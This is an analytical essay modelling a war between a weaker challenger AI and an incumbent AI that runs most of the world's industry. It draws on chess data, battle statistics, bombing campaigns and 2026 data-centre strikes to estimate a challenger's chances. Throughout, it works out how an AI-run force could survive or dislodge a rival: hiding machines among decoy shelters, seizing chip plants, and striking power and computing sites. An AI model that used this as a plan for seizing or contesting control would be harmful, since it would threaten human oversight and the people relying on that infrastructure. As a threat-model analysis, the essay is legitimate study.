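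These material ratios don't carry over directly to war. The Elo formula is mathematically equivalent to the ratio-form contest success function, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A resource ratio R is therefore worth 400 × m × log10(R) points, where m is the exponent in the contest function. A 10 to 1 resource advantage is worth 400 points if m is 1 and 800 if m is 2. In chess, a material ratio of only 1.15 offsets a gap of more than 1,000 points between an international master and a top engine, which implies an m of nearly 50. Material is far more decisive in chess than resources are likely to be in war.

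There is also no example in chess of skill overcoming a material disadvantage close to 10 to 1. The largest handicap in the Leela data, a missing queen and two rooks, gives the opponent just under twice as much material. At 10 to 1, an engine would have its king and about four pawns against a full set. The 1100-rated amateur assumed they could beat Stockfish if it had only a king and three pawns.

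### Many simple AIs against one advanced AI

A game proposed online for AI proxy wars illustrates the trade-off between quantity and quality. One player has N simple AIs, each with a chance p of stealing one coin per turn. The other has a single advanced AI with a chance q of stealing C coins. On average, the simple AIs steal N × p coins and the advanced AI steals C × q, so neither approach is always better.

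Suppose 100 simple AIs each have a 10% chance of stealing one coin per turn, and the advanced AI succeeds half the time. The advanced AI must then steal 20 coins per success to match their average total. Its results also vary more, because it gets either 0 or 20 coins a turn, while the simple AIs usually get between 7 and 13 in total. This variation helps a challenger that needs one large success to dislodge the incumbent, but it endangers one that cannot survive a bad turn.

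The proposal gives rules and averages but no simulation results. It leaves out hidden information and the resources needed to run the AIs, and p, q and C are free parameters. It therefore shows what a challenger would have to achieve, but gives no evidence that greater intelligence could achieve it.

### Could the challenger out-think a superintelligent incumbent?

The historical multipliers come mostly from one side's incompetence. Germany's advantage was 2.85 against the Soviet Union but only 1.54 against Britain and 1.23 against the United States. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios at Kharkov and Kursk, 1943* (2019) also describes the gap with the western Allies as much smaller. An incumbent that has taken over most of the world's industry is unlikely to make mistakes as basic as leaving its tanks behind piles of sand. If its strategy is already close to the best available, even a much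 more intelligent challenger can gain little from better strategy. The incumbent could also study each defeat and send the correction to all its forces.

The usual reply is that small gaps compound over many decisions. If each decision improves the challenger's position relative to the incumbent by 2%, and these gains compound, its relative position improves tenfold after 117 decisions. Leela wins at rook odds in a similar way, gradually reducing its disadvantage until one serious human error makes the game nearly even.

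This reply holds only if the edge lasts. If the incumbent's learning shrinks the 2% edge by a fiftieth of its current size after each decision, the total gain never exceeds a factor of about 2.7. The decisions must also build on each other, because a challenger that is 2% better in each of 117 separate skirmishes is only 2% better overall. The incumbent's larger output also compounds.

Compounding is still a good reason not to set the multiplier at exactly 1. A later AI might have a better design than an incumbent that stopped improving itself for fear of changing its own goals. It might also have studied the incumbent for years. Either would justify a modest advantage, but a tenfold one would require the incumbent to keep making serious errors after seeing their consequences.

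### Low, middle and high values

These multipliers cover skill alone, with equal technology and no surprise. The percentages are the challenger's chances in the ratio form.

| Skill multiplier | 10 to 1, m = 1 | 10 to 1, m = 2 | 3.3 to 1, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 1 | 9% | 1% | 23% |
| Middle: 1.5 | 13% | 2% | 31% |
| High: 3 | 23% | 8% | 47% |

The low value applies if both sides plan about equally well. The true value could be lower, because the incumbent's extra computing could make it the better strategist. The middle value is close to the German advantage over Britain, a gap between two competent armies, with some allowance for compounding. The high value matches the German advantage over the Soviet Union and fits an incumbent that fails to correct a weakness the challenger understands.

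The same range can be used whether the challenger is trying to survive or to dislodge the incumbent, but the high value is harder to justify for dislodging because a long offensive gives the incumbent more chances to notice its own mistakes. A separate multiplier for surprise should apply only to the opening attack. Applying it to every later year of production would assume that the challenger keeps surprising the same enemy.

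## How much terrain, distance and fortification help

A defender can choose its ground, dig in and fight close to its own factories. The position multiplier, V, measures this benefit as how many times more a unit achieves in defence than in attack. A challenger facing an incumbent with R times its resources fights as if the ratio were R ÷ V when it defends, and R × V when it attacks, because the incumbent then has the benefit of defending. If V is 3, a challenger outweighed 10 to 1 fights as if outweighed 3.3 to 1 when defending and 30 to 1 when attacking.

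Crediting the challenger with one multiplier for the whole war is therefore a mistake. V is also uncertain. Losses at Kursk suggest a benefit of about 1.4, while the traditional figure is 3.

### The three-to-one rule

According to an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. In the 1980s the rule became part of a dispute over whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of western Europe. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts how the political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on the rule and the analyst Joshua Epstein attacked it, citing Trevor Dupuy's research on past battles. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, and Dupuy defended them in 1989. (The institute continues Dupuy's work, so it isn't a neutral party.)

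The three-to-one rule applies to a single point of attack, not to the totals for a whole war. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes it as the local concentration an attacker needs to break through a line. An army that only equals its enemy overall can still reach three to one at one point by thinning out its forces elsewhere. An incumbent with a tenfold lead can exceed three to one everywhere at once. But if it spread its 100 units evenly over 30 places, each garrison would have about 3.3 units, and the challenger could break through at one of them by concentrating its 10 units there.

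People also disagree about what happens when the attacker is three times as strong as the defender. According to a 2014 US Army manual, defenders have historically had a better than even chance of winning at about that ratio. In a version of the three-to-one rule that the research organisation RAND documented in 1992, both sides lose the same percentage of their forces at that ratio if the defender has prepared positions in mixed terrain.

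Neither version fits the battle data well. The table shows attackers' success rates from The Dupuy Institute's *Category Force Ratios*, with the number of engagements in brackets.

| Attackers per defender | Division-level engagements, 1904–1991 | American Civil War battles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 42% (77) | 18% (11) |
| 1 to 1.5 | 55% (150) | 36% (14) |
| 1.5 to 2 | 59% (123) | 25% (12) |
| 2 to 2.5 | 71% (56) | 50% (6) |
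| 2.5 to 3 | 83% (53) | – |
| 3 to 3.5 | 69% (48) | 100% (1) |
| 3.5 to 4 | 77% (30) | – |
| 4 to 6 | 65% (66) | 100% (1) |
| 6 to 8 | 88% (17) | – |
| Above 8 | 100% (22) | 100% (1) |

Lawrence (2010), in *Comparing the RAND Version of the 3:1 Rule to Real-World Data*, tested the claim about losses on 98 modern engagements with force ratios near three to one. The two sides' percentage losses were within a factor of two in only 19 of them. In 71, the attacker's loss rate was less than half the defender's. At least half of the 14 attacks by armies using Soviet methods fit the claim, and Lawrence suspects that the rule came from Soviet experience against better-trained Germans.

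In the ratio-form contest success function, an attacker has an even chance when the ratio of its numbers to the defender's equals V. The modern engagements suggest a V of about 1, but that is probably too low, because commanders choose when to attack. The Civil War suggests about 2. It is a cleaner comparison because most officers on both sides had trained at the same academy and the armies used similar weapons, but the sample is only 49 battles. In The Dupuy Institute's 30 engagements from the First World War and nearby years, attackers with a ratio between 1 and 1.8 to 1 won only one of 11. Differences in skill and weapons can outweigh all of this. In the institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019), all four failed attacks from the 1991 Gulf War were Iraqi.

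Attackers won all 22 engagements fought at odds above 8 to 1, the closest cases to the running example. With V = 3 and a decisiveness (m) of 1, a defender outnumbered ten to one should win 23% of the time, and the chance of 22 straight defeats would be about 0.3%. With m = 2, the chance of 22 straight defeats would be 15%. This is only a rough check because not all of these defenders were well dug in, but the result counts against combining a large multiplier with a low m.

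### Distance and the loss-of-strength gradient

An army also weakens as it moves away from home, because it has to spend resources on transport and on guarding its supply lines. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient in 1962. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, describe his diagram, which places two countries on a line and draws each one's military power as a slope. In the simplest formula,

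strength at distance d = S − g × d

where S is the strength at home and g is the loss per kilometre. Suppose the incumbent has 100 units, the challenger has 10, and a force loses one unit for every 100 km. The incumbent arrives with fewer than 10 units if the challenger is more than 9,000 km away. If both sides double in size and g stays the same, the safe distance doubles to 18,000 km, almost as far apart as two places on Earth can be.

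Losing a fixed share of strength per kilometre is more plausible for forces that may grow a lot. If a force loses half its strength every 2,000 km, the incumbent's 100 units shrink to 10 after about 6,600 km, which gives the challenger a V of 10 and lets its 10 units fight evenly at home. This distance stays the same if both sides double in strength. If the challenger attacks over the same distance, it arrives with 1 unit against 100.

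*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), a study of disputes between states, argues that ignoring the loss-of-strength gradient, the decline in a state's power with distance, gives a false picture of relative power. But the gradient isn't fixed. Boulding expected aircraft and missiles to reduce its importance, and forward bases have always reduced it. An AI-run industrial base could also build factories next to the enemy. If the incumbent sets up an outpost of 2 units near a challenger that stays at 10, and the outpost doubles every year, it overtakes the challenger in about 2.3 years. Distance protects a challenger for long only if the challenger can destroy such outposts while they are small.

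### Why growth can favour attackers first and defenders later

Many definitions of the offence-defence balance assume a constant ratio, so that if 3 units of attack just beat 1 unit of defence, 6 units must just beat 2. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption and write the balance as a general contest success function:

expected success = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Success can be a probability, the territory captured or the size of the force that breaks through. One can fix the level of success and find the ratio A/D the attacker needs, or fix the ratio and find how much success it brings. Either answer may change as both sides grow.

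Their model of an invasion works as follows:

1. The attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its force evenly.
2. The attacker fills as many points as it can, up to a maximum density M at each, because overcrowded forces get in each other's way.
3. At each point, the force that breaks through equals the attackers there minus B times the defenders there, or zero if that is negative.

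Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their model with 10 points, M = 1 and B = 2. If two equal forces grow together under these values, 0.8 of a unit breaks through when each side has 1 unit. At 2 or 3 units each, 1.2 units break through, because the attacker can fill more points while the defence is still thin. At 4 units each, only 0.8 does, and at 5 none does, because the defender then has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot concentrate enough force at any of them to overcome it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive scaling. A more complex model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, gives the same pattern.

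The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate both mechanisms. Allied deception made the Germans spread their forces over many possible landing sites, while the Allies massed theirs on five beaches. One of these, Sword, was already congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with far larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible site.

The model covers a single round of fighting, in which a large enough force can protect a challenger outweighed ten to one. If the challenger defends the ten points with 1 unit against 10, 8 attackers break through. If it has 5 units against 50, none do, since only 10 attackers can fit along the front at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding more rounds would usually leave the scaling pattern intact, though they have not explored this in depth. That seems right for equal sides, but at ten to one the incumbent has 40 units waiting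 behind the first 10. Under the model's attrition rule, the first wave and the 5 defenders destroy each other, and the second wave meets no resistance. Over many waves, a fully manned line is therefore worth only a multiplier of B, although it gives the challenger time.

Software defenses may protect a small side better than physical ones. In a second model, attacker and defender independently search for flaws in the defender's software, and the attacker can use only those the defender missed. With 10 flaws and equal effort, the expected number of usable flaws peaks at 2.5, when each side finds 5, and falls to zero once the defender finds all 10. After that, the attacker gains nothing from ten times the effort or from repeated attempts, because patched flaws stay patched. The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, so a challenger that keeps rewriting its control software would lose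 some of this protection.

With missiles, by contrast, growth keeps favouring the attacker. If each interceptor destroys its target 80% of the time and the defender fires one per incoming missile, on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 2,000 out of 10,000. The defender probably can't prevent this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would hit each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might be able to do this without colliding, since drones can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn, but leave the question open.

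For very large automated forces, then, growth helps the defender only if the number of places to protect stays roughly fixed and the attacker can't replace one wave with another. Expanding industrial bases may fail the first condition because they add mines, power lines and factories as they grow. If vulnerable points double whenever the defending force doubles, the force at each point stays the same. A compact challenger could cover its whole perimeter sooner than an incumbent spread over the planet, so it could raid gaps in the incumbent's defenses even when it can't conquer the incumbent.

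### Underground and under the sea

Deep rock forces an attacker through a few entrances, so a small defending force can cover all of them. The personal essay *Colder War* argues that fortifications can resist conventional forces but that the only defence against nuclear bombs is to dig as deep as possible. Depth is more useful for protecting weapons, computers and people than for running heavy industry, because a buried factory still needs ore and energy and has to get rid of its heat. An incumbent that blocks the tunnels and vents may not need to go inside.

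The sea hides submarines and cools their reactors. The hobbyist blog post *Anti-Orbit Laser Submarines* (2017) proposes nuclear-powered submarines armed with lasers as a last defence once an enemy fleet in orbit has beaten everything else. The submarines could keep fighting after the surface was lost, but they would still need factories to build replacements. To preserve an industrial base as well as a hidden force, a challenger would have to put chip plants and machine shops on the seabed, which is much harder than building submarines.

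### In orbit, among the asteroids and between the stars

Orbit near Earth may be a poor place to defend. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that space offers little concealment, few fortified positions and no nearby supply bases, so defenders lose the main advantages they have on the ground, and that the factors that exhaust ground offensives are weaker there. He recommends defending through a "parallel offensive" of immediate counterattacks that seize the initiative. He draws on the military theorists Clausewitz and Corbett and doesn't estimate a multiplier for the effect. It is still plausible that defense is weaker in orbit, because light crosses the 36,000 km to geostationary orbit in about an eighth of a second, which leaves a satellite almost no chance to dodge a laser.

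An aligned AI might not have reached space by the time the war starts. According to the online post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, the AI might be controlled by companies, police forces or militaries that neither want to settle space nor have a mandate to do so. A commenter suggested that an AI on Earth could wreck a giant structure in space with a comparatively cheap projectile, but expected this advantage to fade as the side in space gained access to far more solar energy than Earth can supply.

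Attacks across the distances between asteroids involve long delays. If light takes 15 minutes to travel between attacker and target, the attacker aims a laser with information that will be half an hour old when the beam arrives. In that time a habitat accelerating at a thousandth of Earth's gravity can move about 16 km from its predicted position. The asteroid itself follows a predictable orbit, so the delay doesn't protect a mine or smelter fixed to it. Guided missiles can correct their aim on the way, but they may take months to arrive, which gives defenders time to respond.

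At much greater distances, delay dominates. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between civilisations that control the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years apart. Each attacking weapon has a weakness:

- Lasers arrive without warning, but the attacker has to aim at positions that are 5 million years out of date. They can destroy anything that orbits a star predictably, but they mostly miss habitats that change course at random.
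- Projectiles at 90% of the speed of light can steer towards such habitats. They also give up to about 250,000 years of warning, and the defender only has to push them slightly off course.
- Invasion ships have to brake, which makes them visible for thousands of years, and then fight an enemy whose factories are all nearby.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender needs far less energy than its attacker. An attacker that wants resources would therefore lose more than it gained, although one that hates the defender might attack anyway.

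The anonymous review *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* raises nine objections. The largest concerns diffraction, the spreading of a beam with distance. The radius of the spot is

r = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ aperture

where the aperture is the width of the laser array. Millidge supposes that apertures thousands of kilometres wide could hit a target a few hundred kilometres across. The review puts the required width at 10^14 to 10^15 metres. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a 300 km spot radius, however, the formula gives about 10^11 metres, or two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge's laser is still far too small, but by a smaller factor than the review claims.

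Another objection is that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile takes a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules. Accelerating that projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10^26 joules, a million times as much, so the defender keeps its advantage. The reviewer also points out that black holes make bad shields because they focus light, and that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, but thinks the conclusion probably still holds, partly because diffraction hurts the attacker.

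For a challenger with fewer resources, the most important objection is that Millidge assumes two equal sides. He allows for differences of up to about a factor of ten, so a ten-to-one war is at the edge of his argument. He also says that the defender's advantage becomes small between neighbouring solar systems, so his conclusion is compatible with Kleitz's, which concerns a very different distance. The intergalactic case is relevant to a challenger on Earth only if part of its industry can escape and grow far away before the incumbent follows.

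### Values for the ten-to-one challenger

The chances below use the ratio form with m = 1 and assume equal skill and technology. The value for exposed orbits only illustrates Kleitz's argument, since he gives no number.

| Position | V | Surviving: ratio and chance | Dislodging: ratio and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed orbit near Earth | 0.5 | 20 to 1, 5% | 5 to 1, 17% |
| No advantage | 1 | 10 to 1, 9% | 10 to 1, 9% |
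| Ordinary prepared ground | 1.5 | 6.7 to 1, 13% | 15 to 1, 6% |
| Strong fortification | 3 | 3.3 to 1, 23% | 30 to 1, 3% |
| Great distance, no forward bases | 10 | 1 to 1, 50% | 100 to 1, 1% |

The multiplier for dislodging depends on where the incumbent's industry is, not on where the challenger hides. For a challenger that attacks satellites from deep tunnels, V might be 3 for surviving and 0.5 for the attack on satellites. While the incumbent is only partly mobilized, strong fortification lowers the ratio of committed resources from 3.3 to 1.1 and raises the challenger's chance of surviving to 47%.

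An attacker can also gain the defensive advantage by seizing something valuable that the enemy then has to retake. Suppose the incumbent guards an irreplaceable chip plant with 2 units and V is 3. Under the linear law the guards count as 6, so the challenger can take the plant with its 10 units and have 4 left. Those 4 then count as 12 in defence. The incumbent still has 98 units elsewhere, so the challenger keeps the plant only if distance, surprise or other threats prevent the incumbent from sending more than 12 of them.

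## What it costs to destroy hardened, dispersed or mobile targets

Most of an AI-run industrial base stays far from any battle, and its safety depends on how much an enemy has to spend to destroy it. The cost-exchange ratio measures this by dividing the value an attacker destroys by the value it spends. An attacker that uses $1 million of missiles to wreck a $5 million factory achieves a ratio of 5.

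The attacker also pays for shots that miss and shots at worthless targets:

expected cost of a kill = c ÷ (h × q)

Here c is the price of one weapon, h is the chance that it destroys its aim point, and q is the chance that the aim point is real. If the attacker also risks an aircraft, c should include the price of the aircraft times the chance of losing it.

### One machine and ten shelters

Suppose the challenger owns a machine worth $20 million, and each of the incumbent's missiles costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of destroying what it is aimed at. Destroying the machine in the open costs $1.25 million on average, so the cost-exchange ratio, the machine's value divided by the cost of destroying it, is 16. The challenger then builds ten shelters for $0.3 million each and moves the machine among them at random. Each missile now has a one in ten chance of being aimed at the right shelter,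 so the average cost of destroying the machine rises to $12.5 million and the ratio falls to 1.6.

The cost rises the full tenfold only if the machine keeps moving between attacks or the attacker strikes every shelter at once. If the machine stays put and the attacker can see what each missile destroyed, the attacker can strike one shelter at a time and stop once it hits the machine. On average, that happens at the fifth or sixth shelter and costs about $6.9 million.

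Each extra shelter costs the challenger $0.3 million and the incumbent $1.25 million, about four times as much. If both sides put the same share of their war effort into this contest, that ratio lets the challenger add shelters faster than the incumbent can pay to counter them when the incumbent commits equal resources or 3.3 times as much, but not when it commits ten times as much. At 10 to 1, a shelter has to cost less than a tenth of what the incumbent spends on it.

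Better sensing can cancel most of the benefit of hiding machines among empty shelters. Suppose a sensor raises an alarm at 90% of the shelters that hold a machine and at 10% of the empty ones. Half of its alarms are then correct, and the price of a kill drops from $12.5 million to $2.5 million. If the false alarm rate falls to 1%, the price drops to $1.4 million, almost the same as for a machine in the open.

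### The MX shelter plan

In 1979 the Carter administration chose a scheme like this for the MX nuclear missile. OTA's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by a research office of the US Congress, describes 200 missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. A truck would shuffle each missile and 22 decoys among 23 shelters. OTA assumed that a warhead had an 85% chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at, so the Soviet Union would have needed an average of 27 warheads to destroy one missile carrying ten.

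The attacker could erode the defender's apparent advantage in that exchange by building more warheads. On OTA's assumptions, 100 of the 200 missiles would survive an attack by 2,700 warheads. If Soviet forces kept growing as they had in the 1970s, about 7,000 warheads would be available for the attack by 1990, and only about 17 missiles would survive. For 100 to survive that larger attack, the defender would need 360 missiles and 8,250 shelters. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, warned that without limits on Soviet warheads the system might need more shelters, a missile defence or both.

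OTA estimated that the original plan would cost $43.5 billion in 1980 dollars, including ten years of operation, and the larger one $62.4 billion. Each additional shelter, with its share of the additional missiles, would therefore have cost about $5 million. The United States would gain from this race only if a Soviet warhead and its share of a missile cost more than that. Construction would have been so slow that Congress would have had to choose the number of shelters years before anyone knew how many warheads to expect.

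All of these figures assume that the missiles stayed hidden. The decoys had to match them in everything a sensor could detect, including their metal content, which OTA considered the equivalent of a new technology. If the Soviet Union had learned which shelters were occupied, it would have needed only 200 warheads instead of 4,600. In March 1981, the Reagan administration set up a panel to review the plan, according to Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*. The administration dropped the shelters that autumn, so nobody found out whether the deception would have worked.

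A working factory is harder to hide than a stored missile because it draws power, gives off heat, and takes in materials. The challenger could shelter weapons, spare machine tools and idle computers, but probably not a steelworks.

### Hardening

Concrete and rock lower h, the chance that a weapon destroys its target. If a bunker cuts that chance from 80% to 20%, the average cost of destroying the target with $1 million weapons rises from $1.25 million to $5 million. The defender has to pay for the bunker, and supplying and cooling what is inside becomes harder.

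The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), a reprint of the US government's 1945 findings, describes a case where hardening worked. For about six months from late 1942, Allied bombers made German submarine bases and yards their chief target but achieved little, because their bombs did not penetrate the 12-foot concrete roofs of the submarine pens. The submarines had to leave the pens to attack, however, and in the spring of 1943 the Allies defeated them at sea with warships and radar-equipped aircraft.

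Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is a modern example. It lies so deep inside a mountain that only the United States could attack it with conventional weapons. In June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers, more than a third of the fleet, dropped twelve of the country's largest conventional bombs on Fordow and two more on another site. According to a leaked early intelligence assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. In the months that followed, inspectors could not confirm where Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was. Because Iran could move the uranium, it may have been safer than the plant.

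### Dispersal

Splitting a factory into ten small ones gives the attacker ten targets but loses economies of scale. A rule of thumb in chemical engineering is that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power 0.6. On that rule, ten plants, each with a tenth of the capacity, together cost 2.5 times as much as one large plant. The owner of a $20 million plant would pay an extra $30 million to raise the attacker's cost from $1.25 million to $12.5 million, an increase that shelters achieved for $3 million. Dispersal is better suited to light assembly, such as putting drones together, where a small workshop loses little efficiency.

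German aircraft production is the classic example of successful dispersal. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Allied bombers dropped about 5,000 tons of bombs on 14 plants in 1943, and monthly deliveries of the standard German fighter, the Me 109, fell from 725 in July to 357 in December. In one week of February 1944 the bombers dropped another 3,600 tons, and within weeks they had hit every known aircraft plant in Germany. Yet deliveries were higher in March than in January. The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the attacks on the plants.

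Dispersal was only part of the reason. The Germans had many more airframe factories than they were using, and machine tools usually survived when the buildings around them collapsed. Much of German industry worked a single shift, so managers could move work to idle machines. An AI-run base that already uses its machines day and night would have no such reserve. Dispersal also caused some of the fall in output in 1943. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* calls dispersal one of the most important effects of strategic bombing.

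The US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids on Germany's ball-bearing industry had any measurable effect on essential war production. The industry had looked like a promising target because nearly every weapon needed ball bearings and about half of Germany's came from plants around Schweinfurt. The first raid, in August 1943, cut the town's output to 35% of its previous level. On the second, in October, the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers, or 27% of the fleet's value, not counting fuel, bombs and crews. They did not return for four months, during which Germany dispersed the industry, used its stocks and redesigned equipment to need fewer ball bearings.

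### The oil campaign

Oil turned out differently because Germany got almost all its aviation fuel from 13 synthetic plants, which were too large and complicated to split up. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reports that their total output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks of May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September, and that aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons to 5,000. Stocks ran out in about six months. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks to stop the Russians at the Vistula, but they could not move for lack of fuel. The raids also reduced supplies of explosives and synthetic rubber, which depended on chemicals from the same plants.

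Germany repaired these plants as energetically as the others, with up to 350,000 workers, but the bombers kept coming back. If repairs take r days and raids come every T days, a plant works for a fraction 1 − r ÷ T of the time. Leuna, the largest plant, restarted about ten days after the first raid. Bombers attacked it 22 times in about a year, or once every 17 days, so by the formula it should have run 41% of the time. But its output averaged 9% of capacity, because it usually restarted at partial strength and later repairs took longer. Keeping this one plant down took 6,552 bomber sorties and 18,328 tons of bombs, half as much again as the whole campaign against ball bearings.

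Once the Allies controlled the air, they could afford to bomb the same targets again every 17 days. Meilinger (2011), in *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*, puts the cost of all US heavy bombers at $9.2 billion, or 5% of US armaments spending. A challenger with a tenth of its enemy's resources would find it much harder to strike that often. Its best targets are those that take a long time to repair, because it can strike them less often.

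Factory output also overstates how many weapons reach the front. German fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, but only a minority of the new planes appeared in combat. The Survey could not determine what happened to the rest. It suggested losses on the way to the front, destruction on airfields, a lack of fuel or pilots, and inflated production figures. In *How the War Was Won* (2015), the historian Phillips O'Brien argues more broadly that Allied air and sea power destroyed far more Axis equipment before it reached the battlefield than armies destroyed on it, counting weapons never built and those lost in transit and training. If he is right, an attrition model should deduct a large share of factory output for a side that has lost control of the air.

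### Mobility and the data-centre strikes of 2026

When a target moves, the attacker's information about its location goes out of date. If a machine moves once a day and an attack arrives six hours after a sighting, the machine is still there 75% of the time. With a delay of a day or more, the sighting is useless. But moving reduces output, since a machine that needs four hours a day to pack up, travel and restart loses a sixth of its working time. Continuous surveillance and faster weapons defeat mobility, and an incumbent with ten times as many satellites and drones would probably have both.

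Computers are among the easier parts of an industrial base to move. Several armed forces attacked data centres in 2026. Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March and damaged another in Bahrain. Mint's *Decoded* reports that Amazon said in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, while most customers had restarted elsewhere from copies. Georgia Tech reports that a missile struck an Iranian bank's data centre in Tehran in March and that Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle site in Dubai in April.

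The largest attacks came in Russia. In early September, the government was reported to have told data centre operators to deploy drone defences (Cimpanu 2026, *Russia tells data centers to deploy drone defenses*). A month later, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six data centres run by Yandex, Russia's main internet company, within a week (Antoniuk 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Two shut down completely. By one estimate in *Атаки дронов на дата-центры России усугубили дефицит мощностей* (2026), Yandex lost about 115 megawatts of capacity. The article puts replacement times at two to six months for power and cooling equipment, about a year and a half for a new building, and up to two years for supercomputers under sanctions.

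Accounts of the damage to the computers conflict. Four specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* were convinced the damage was serious, because the buildings used outside air for cooling and could have drawn soot over the circuit boards. On 26 October Yandex said its three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). They were still offline then, and the company has an obvious reason to play down its losses. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex later admitted it could not recover 2.84% of customer data, partly because of critical damage to equipment.

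Copies protected most of the rest. ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* cites a Russian minister as saying that Yandex switched key systems to backup sites it had prepared. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* counts about five Russian data centres struck in October and mentions reports that some firms were moving work abroad. For an AI-run base, these cases suggest that bombing cannot easily erase the AI itself, since a copy needs only storage, but that destroying the power and cooling it runs on is much easier.

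### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

Drones have lowered c. The manufacturer of the FP-1 drone says in Interfax-Ukraine's *Fire Point* that the drone disabled several modules of Yandex's largest data centre. Press reports in 2025 put the drone's price at about $55,000, so a thousand would cost $55 million. The Russian estimates put the cost of power, cooling and other engineering systems for a somewhat smaller data centre at several hundred million dollars. An attacker could lose most of a thousand drones and still destroy more value than it spent if the rest wrecked the site.

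Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 had an even more lopsided ratio of damage to cost. Trucks carried 117 small drones close to the airfields, where the bombers stood in the open. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. At Ukraine's valuation, those 10 would be worth about $1.7 billion. The drones cost about $1.2 million at $10,000 each, a high estimate, so the ratio is more than 1,000. This leaves out the cost of a year and a half of preparation. The ratio is also a guide only to an opening attack, because Russia now knows to look for trucks.

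The defender's choice of interceptor can determine which side spends more. In 2025, estimates for an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone ranged from $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor missile cost about $4 million. A defender that fires one Patriot missile at a $35,000 drone spends more than a hundred times as much as the attacker. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each. If each costs $3,000 and half of them succeed, stopping a $35,000 Shahed costs an average of $6,000, about a sixth of the Shahed's price.

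Comparing the missile's price with the attack drone's leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. Using a $4 million missile to save a $300 million plant makes sense until the missiles run out. In Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*, the economist Noah Smith expects fast guns and later lasers to make interception cheaper still, but says he isn't a military expert and can't tell whether they will beat drones and missiles. If drones stay ahead, he thinks victory may go to the economy that makes more of them, which would favour the incumbent.

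### Spreading forces over many targets

Both sides have to choose which places to attack and which to guard. The Colonel Blotto game, which the French mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921, is a simple model of this choice. Two commanders secretly divide their forces among several sites of equal value. Whoever sends more to a site wins it, and each wants to win as many sites as possible.

With ten sites or fewer, an incumbent with 100 units can place at least 10 at each, so a challenger with 10 units cannot outnumber it anywhere. With 20 or more, the challenger does best by abandoning about nine-tenths of the sites at random and matching the incumbent's average strength at the others. It then wins half of the sites it contests, or 5% of the total. At a force ratio of R to 1, the weaker side wins a share of 1 ÷ 2R, provided there are at least 2R sites, so at 3.3 to 1 it wins 15%. The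 challenger benefits from having many sites to fight over, but it gets less than the 9% of the symmetry argument because the larger force at each site always wins in this game.

The result changes if losing any one site stops the whole system. If the incumbent spreads its 100 units evenly over 20 such sites, each has 5, and the challenger can overwhelm any of them with its 10. The incumbent could guard some sites more heavily and make the challenger guess which ones, but that leaves the others weaker. The challenger is in even more danger if its own base depends on every site, because with five sites it can put only 2 units at each, and the incumbent can send 20.

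Spare links usually protect better than guards. In the earlier example, a challenger with a 24% chance of success per attempt had a 92% chance of destroying a single chip plant in nine attempts. If the incumbent has three plants and needs only one, the challenger must succeed three times before the incumbent can rebuild, and its chance of doing so in nine attempts falls to 37%.

### Which parts of an AI-run base are single links

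A part of an industrial base is a single link if its loss stops everything that depends on it, nothing can replace it, and repairs take longer than stocks last. In 1943, Germany's oil supply met this test. Its ball bearing supply also seemed to, but didn't. The table applies the test to an AI-run base.

| Part | How soon its loss hurts | Time to replace | What removes the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
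| Power grid | At once | Days for a line, often years for large transformers | Local generation, spare transformers |
| Computing sites | At once | Months to about two years | Copies of the software, spare machines elsewhere |
| Fuel and chemical plants | Weeks or months, as stocks run out | Days or weeks for partial output | Larger stocks, electric machines |
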